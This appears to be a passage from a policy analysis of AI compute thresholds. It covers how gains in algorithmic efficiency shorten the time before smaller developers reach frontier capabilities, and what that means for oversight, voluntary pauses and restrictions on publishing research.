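Downloading an open-weight model makes the biggest difference, because it can remove the wait. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which this developer already has. The table above counts only developers that could train such a model themselves. The number that could use or adapt one may be far larger, and depends on whether anyone publishes the weights.

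### Forecasts of models above a compute threshold

Published forecasts mostly count models by the compute used to train them. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning used Epoch AI's data on notable models to project how future releases would be distributed by training compute. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). The European Union's AI Act uses the 10²⁵ threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and the 10²⁶ threshold comes from a US rule on AI exports that the government has since abandoned.

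Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, based on investment and on how companies divide their compute among models. If the number grew by the same percentage each year between those dates, it would be about 45 in 2028, at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

Neither forecast depends on a rate of efficiency gain, because both count operations. They help with planning by predicting how many models regulators would have to deal with if the threshold stays fixed, but they don't predict how many developers will have a particular capability.

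The number of models above a compute threshold can differ from the number of capable developers because a company can release several such models, and because the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps changing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 should match one that would have taken 9×10²⁶ in 2026. A developer in 2028 could reproduce the ability of a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only about 1.1×10²⁵. The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about twice as high, would therefore be a better estimate of the number of models with that ability. It would still be too high, since it includes older models trained with less efficient methods. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, below either threshold in the forecast.

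Kumar and Manning's figures also provide a check on the illustrative distribution, but only a rough one, because their forecast counts models and the table counts developers. Lowering the threshold tenfold raises both ends of their range by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule. That increase is close to the one s = ⅓ gives. With s = ⅓, there would be 21 developers after two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 46 if it improves tenfold a year.

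Compute and capability are hard to separate even for existing models. Many companies don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI used test scores as one way to find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It looked for models that scored at least as high as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold, such as the original GPT-4, and then estimated the compute of each. As methods improve, more models will reach such scores with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a high score will become weaker evidence of a large training run.

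*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, does include efficiency in its forecast. It projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, the largest training runs could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. With better algorithms included, their effective compute could be about a million times GPT-4's, so the forecast assumes a further 1,000-fold gain from efficiency. Over seven years, that is 2.7-fold a year. Over the same period, efficiency growth of 1.57-fold a year would produce only about a 24-fold gain, and tenfold a year would produce a ten million-fold gain.

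### Whether compute thresholds should rise or fall

Governments use compute thresholds because they can apply them before anyone has tested a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider training compute the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that need closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

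How a threshold should change depends on its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold that rises over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, which keeps the work manageable and spares small developers. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

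A rising threshold also exempts more capable models every year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the threshold rose at that pace and efficiency improved threefold a year, the effective compute of the best exempt models would grow 15-fold a year, compared with threefold under a fixed threshold. A threshold meant to prevent a fixed capability would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same effect.

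*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds may need very frequent updates because of efficiency gains, and advises against basing them on training compute alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a researcher, Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Distillation and fine-tuning can keep a capable model below the threshold, and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without further training.

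Regulators can keep a threshold current by testing what models near it can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators should have the power to revise thresholds quickly and should use a broad set of capability tests, without trying to identify the exact point at which a danger appears. Regulators would then not have to choose between 3-fold and 60-fold in advance. But at 60-fold a year, the compute needed for a capability falls almost threefold every three months, so an annual review would be too slow.

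### How long oversight of large developers would be enough

Because the largest developers usually reach dangerous capabilities first, Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing them can address the worst risks "at least for a time". The waiting-time formula gives the length of that time. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, overseeing every run above 10²⁵ FLOP stops being enough once the compute requirement has fallen tenfold.

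A much stricter regime would cover nearly all large groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. The largest cluster allowed outside such a facility could perform about 10²³ useful operations in a year.

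| Yearly fall in compute | Until a 10²⁶ FLOP capability needs 10²⁵ | Until it needs 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | 11 years | 32 years |
| 1.57× | 5.1 years | 15 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 20 months |

At the slow rates, governments could oversee a few companies for years and still have time to react. At rates of tenfold or more, they would have to extend oversight to small clusters almost immediately or prepare for the capability to spread. If ten small clusters trained one model together over the internet without losing much efficiency, the times in the last column would fall by about two years at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

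The proposed agreement has less room for error than that column suggests, because it prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An unmonitored cluster could do a tenth of that in a year, so the times in the middle column apply. After two years of threefold annual gains, such a cluster could train a model as capable as those the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues conclude that the permitted cluster size would also have to shrink threefold each year. It would fall from 16 chips to a single H100 after two and a half years, and consumer computers would eventually become a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

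Oversight of training also fails if a model's weights leak, however slowly algorithmic efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and a developer has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require leading developers to share information about their advanced models, so that society can prepare before a capability spreads. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that governance should also cover algorithms, data and decentralised compute. These measures become more important the faster the compute requirement falls, but there is also less time to set them up.

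### Restraint by a few leaders

Leading companies could also agree to pause before developing a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause is likely to work only while few developers can reach that capability. In the illustrative count with s = ½, a pause that needs 10 participants today would need 12 after two years at 1.24-fold a year, 30 at threefold and 100 at tenfold. Beyond some number of participants, voluntary agreement is no longer realistic and only governments could enforce a pause.

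Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but no one enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They base these figures on how far behind each country's models have been, without assuming a rate of efficiency gain.

Six months is less than the 8 to 13 months needed to close a tenfold gap in compute if compute grows threefold a year and efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year. Closing the gap in six months would require efficiency to improve about 33-fold a year. Distillation could explain the difference, but a follower can't copy abilities that nobody has developed, so its progress might slow once it reached the paused frontier.

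A pause by a few companies would therefore probably gain between six months and a little over a year before a well-funded rival caught up. That could be enough time to fix a known security problem or prepare a defence, but it is far shorter than the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want. A pause also reduces the leaders' advantage, which matters if they use their best models to defend against attacks that use weaker ones.

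### Restricting research and publication

Instead of lowering compute thresholds as methods improve, governments could try to slow the improvement. According to *The Closing Window*, any restraint that lasts more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. Scher and colleagues argue in more detail that steady progress would undermine a limit on compute within years, and that a sudden advance could do so with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, about two years' worth of progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limit would be useless.

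They also accept that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, and governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Inspectors would interview these researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. About half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued needed no more than one server, so a secret research project could be hard to detect.

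Restricting publication is a milder measure, and its effect depends on whether it delays methods or blocks them. A six-month embargo adds at most six months to a developer's wait, which is a small part of the ten-year wait at 1.57-fold annual gains but almost half of the 13-month wait at 60-fold. If secrecy permanently halved the rate on a logarithmic scale, so that a small developer got a 1.7-fold gain each year instead of threefold, its wait would double from 4.2 years to 8.4.

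Lasting secrecy looks difficult, because other developers rediscover methods and staff take them to new employers. Papers on model design may also be the wrong thing to restrict. Patel and Han measured an efficiency gain of 1.51-fold a year from better data alone. At that rate, a developer cut off from every new model recipe would wait about 11 years instead of 10, though the rate may not hold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Blocking publication would also deprive universities of methods they use for harmless purposes, while the largest companies could keep making their own discoveries.

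Scale-dependent gains weaken the case for restricting algorithmic research if governments also limit compute. But Forethought points out that research restrictions would also work less well than expected if compute keeps growing. It discusses AI 2040, a proposal to increase the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. With that much compute, even a badly implemented version of a scale-dependent method would clearly outperform the older method, so researchers would probably discover it despite the restrictions.
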